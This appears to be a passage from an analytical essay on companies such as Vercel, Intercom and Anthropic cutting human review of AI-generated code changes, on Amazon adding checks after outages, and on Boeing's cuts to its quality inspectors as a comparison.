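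Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how the web-hosting company stopped requiring human review for many changes to its largest code repository. The repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week, which used to take an average of 29 hours to merge. Reviewers approved over half of them without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel then had a language model rate the risk of each change, for about five cents each. Changes to payments, logins, security or data still need human review, while changes to styling or documentation can merge without it.

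Vercel introduced this in stages. The model first labelled changes without affecting anything, then showed engineers its reasons, and finally began approving changes. The company also decided beforehand to end the experiment if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their usual rate.

Vercel had to revert none of the first 671 changes that skipped review. By the rule of three, the long-run revert rate for such changes is below about 0.45%, and Vercel's slightly different method gives 0.6%. Among 513 low-risk changes that people did review, it reverted two. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so this isn't a fair comparison. But it's hard to see how reviewing the skipped changes could have paid for itself. Even with an error rate of 0.45% and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, a $10 review would be worthwhile only if each uncaught error cost more than about $3,200, and few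 errors in low-risk changes, such as a button's colour, cost that much.

Vercel calls its old mandatory review "theater", so it was mostly cutting a check that had already stopped working. The rule favors cutting review whether p or d is close to zero, but a low d might have been fixable, and on risky changes it partly was. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6% to 27%. However, the share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny barely changed, at about 12%, and a person had approved the one change that led to an incident and a rollback.

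The model rates only 92% of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve could merge without a reviewer unless another rule stops it. Vercel has such rules, including one that always requires a person to review changes to protected parts of the code.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, made a similar cut for a similar reason. *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that people at the company couldn't properly review the volume of code its agents wrote. An agent now approves 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer, and it refuses large ones, which are harder to check and to undo. Intercom could already recover from mistakes, since a merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average and its author has to watch for trouble and be ready to reverse it.

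Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its back-end code, compared with 5.39% of changes written by people. Part of this tenfold gap may arise because agents get smaller and more routine jobs. Wilmers and colleagues found no such gap at Anthropic when they compared similar code.

Other firms have followed. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, a messaging-software company, has had 500 AI-approved changes without a production incident, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* credits Intercom and one other company with publishing the method first. Firms that copy one another learn mostly from successes, because a company whose unreviewed change had caused a disaster would be less willing to write about it.

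These firms also announce their cuts. In the competition example, we would not expect this if customers punished firms for cutting. The firms evidently expect customers to accept the change, or even to admire it. A customer who relied on audit certificates might not notice it. Vercel says it remained compliant with SOC 2, a common standard for how service companies protect customers' data, because such standards require a consistent and documented process rather than a human reviewer. Intercom worked with its auditors to confirm much the same thing. Customers could judge firms' oversight much better if an auditor published each firm's detection rate.

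### Anthropic's move from one approval to none

Anthropic changed its policy within a year. Early in 2026, it released a team of agents to review code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published with the release, reported that Anthropic's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. The agents raised the share of pull requests that got substantive comments from 16% to 54%. But they could not approve pull requests, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call".

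By October, the team that makes Claude Code no longer required a person to approve every change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team aims to use as little human review time as it can without causing more reverts or incidents.

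The team kept its automated checks and added more. Every change goes through tests, a group of agents that look for bugs, and a separate security review. The team also spent heavily on making mistakes easy to undo. New features go to Anthropic's own employees first, and engineers can switch them off quickly. This fits the prediction that firms will cut human sign-off before automated checks. The automated checks can be expensive too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

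From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The team may still have had more mistakes to clean up, because if the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, it would have reverted 20% more changes than before. Reverts also exclude mistakes that nobody found.

Wang says that review also builds a shared understanding of the code. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody now keeps a complete mental model of the program, about 90% of which Claude writes. That understanding is intangible capital too, and it can wear out as firm C's tests do. Losing it may not matter while agents can explain the code on request, but it would matter a great deal in an outage that the agents couldn't diagnose, a risk that a low revert rate doesn't rule out.

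Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question. In November it launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of pull requests as the new constraint on software teams.

### Amazon adds reviewers

Amazon added oversight after an outage in December 2025 affected a tool that shows cloud customers their spending. The Stack reports that the Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, attributed the outage to the company's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or none, but it still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If its account is right, a tighter permission limit would have addressed the cause more directly than peer review, and with less labour.

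In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that a senior vice president told staff to expect "controlled friction" when they change the most critical systems. NDTV reports that the measures cover roughly 335 systems and are temporary, part of a 90-day reset.

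Accounts differ on how much human sign-off Amazon requires for AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for these changes. Amazon denies requiring this. It also says only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code.

According to Amazon, that one incident happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The wiki is a small example of what firm C does. Someone once paid to document how the system worked, but nobody kept the documentation current, and the problem appeared only when an agent relied on it.

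Amazon temporarily added checks where errors do the most damage, as a firm following the rule would do if it suddenly doubted its estimate of p. But these accounts don't show that Amazon had earlier removed a human review. They are evidence that firms add checks after failures, not that firms cut too much review and then restore it. No firm appears to have published a clear case of cutting human review of its agents, being harmed as a result and restoring it.

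### Nine hundred inspectors

An older case from manufacturing shows more of that sequence. In 2019, while trying to build aircraft faster, Boeing told its machinists' union that it planned to cut about 900 quality inspector jobs over two years. It argued that better tools and more stable processes had made many second inspections unnecessary. Deming's rule would suggest much the same for a process with few defects.

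In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers at the factory had opened the panel for a repair and that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Nobody had recorded the work, so no inspector knew to check it. Boeing then added inspections, and the American regulator limited how many 737 Max aircraft the company could build each month.

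The pressure to produce more and the return of inspections after a failure both match the prediction. The choice of what to cut doesn't, because inspections of work that passengers' lives depend on should have been among the last to go. The cut also may not have caused the accident. Boeing said in 2024 that it had 20% more inspectors than in 2019, and an extra inspector would not have helped without a record of the repair. A firm that relies on its agents to request their own checks has the same weakness.

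For AI agents, the later parts of the predicted order remain almost untested. All the published figures from firms that removed review are for code, where tests are cheap, mistakes often show up quickly and an engineer can restore the previous version. Comparable figures for refunds, purchasing or legal work would be a much stronger test. The theory would be seriously weakened if firms dropped sign-off on supplier payments but kept it on web pages, or switched off five-cent software checks but still paid people to review the same work.
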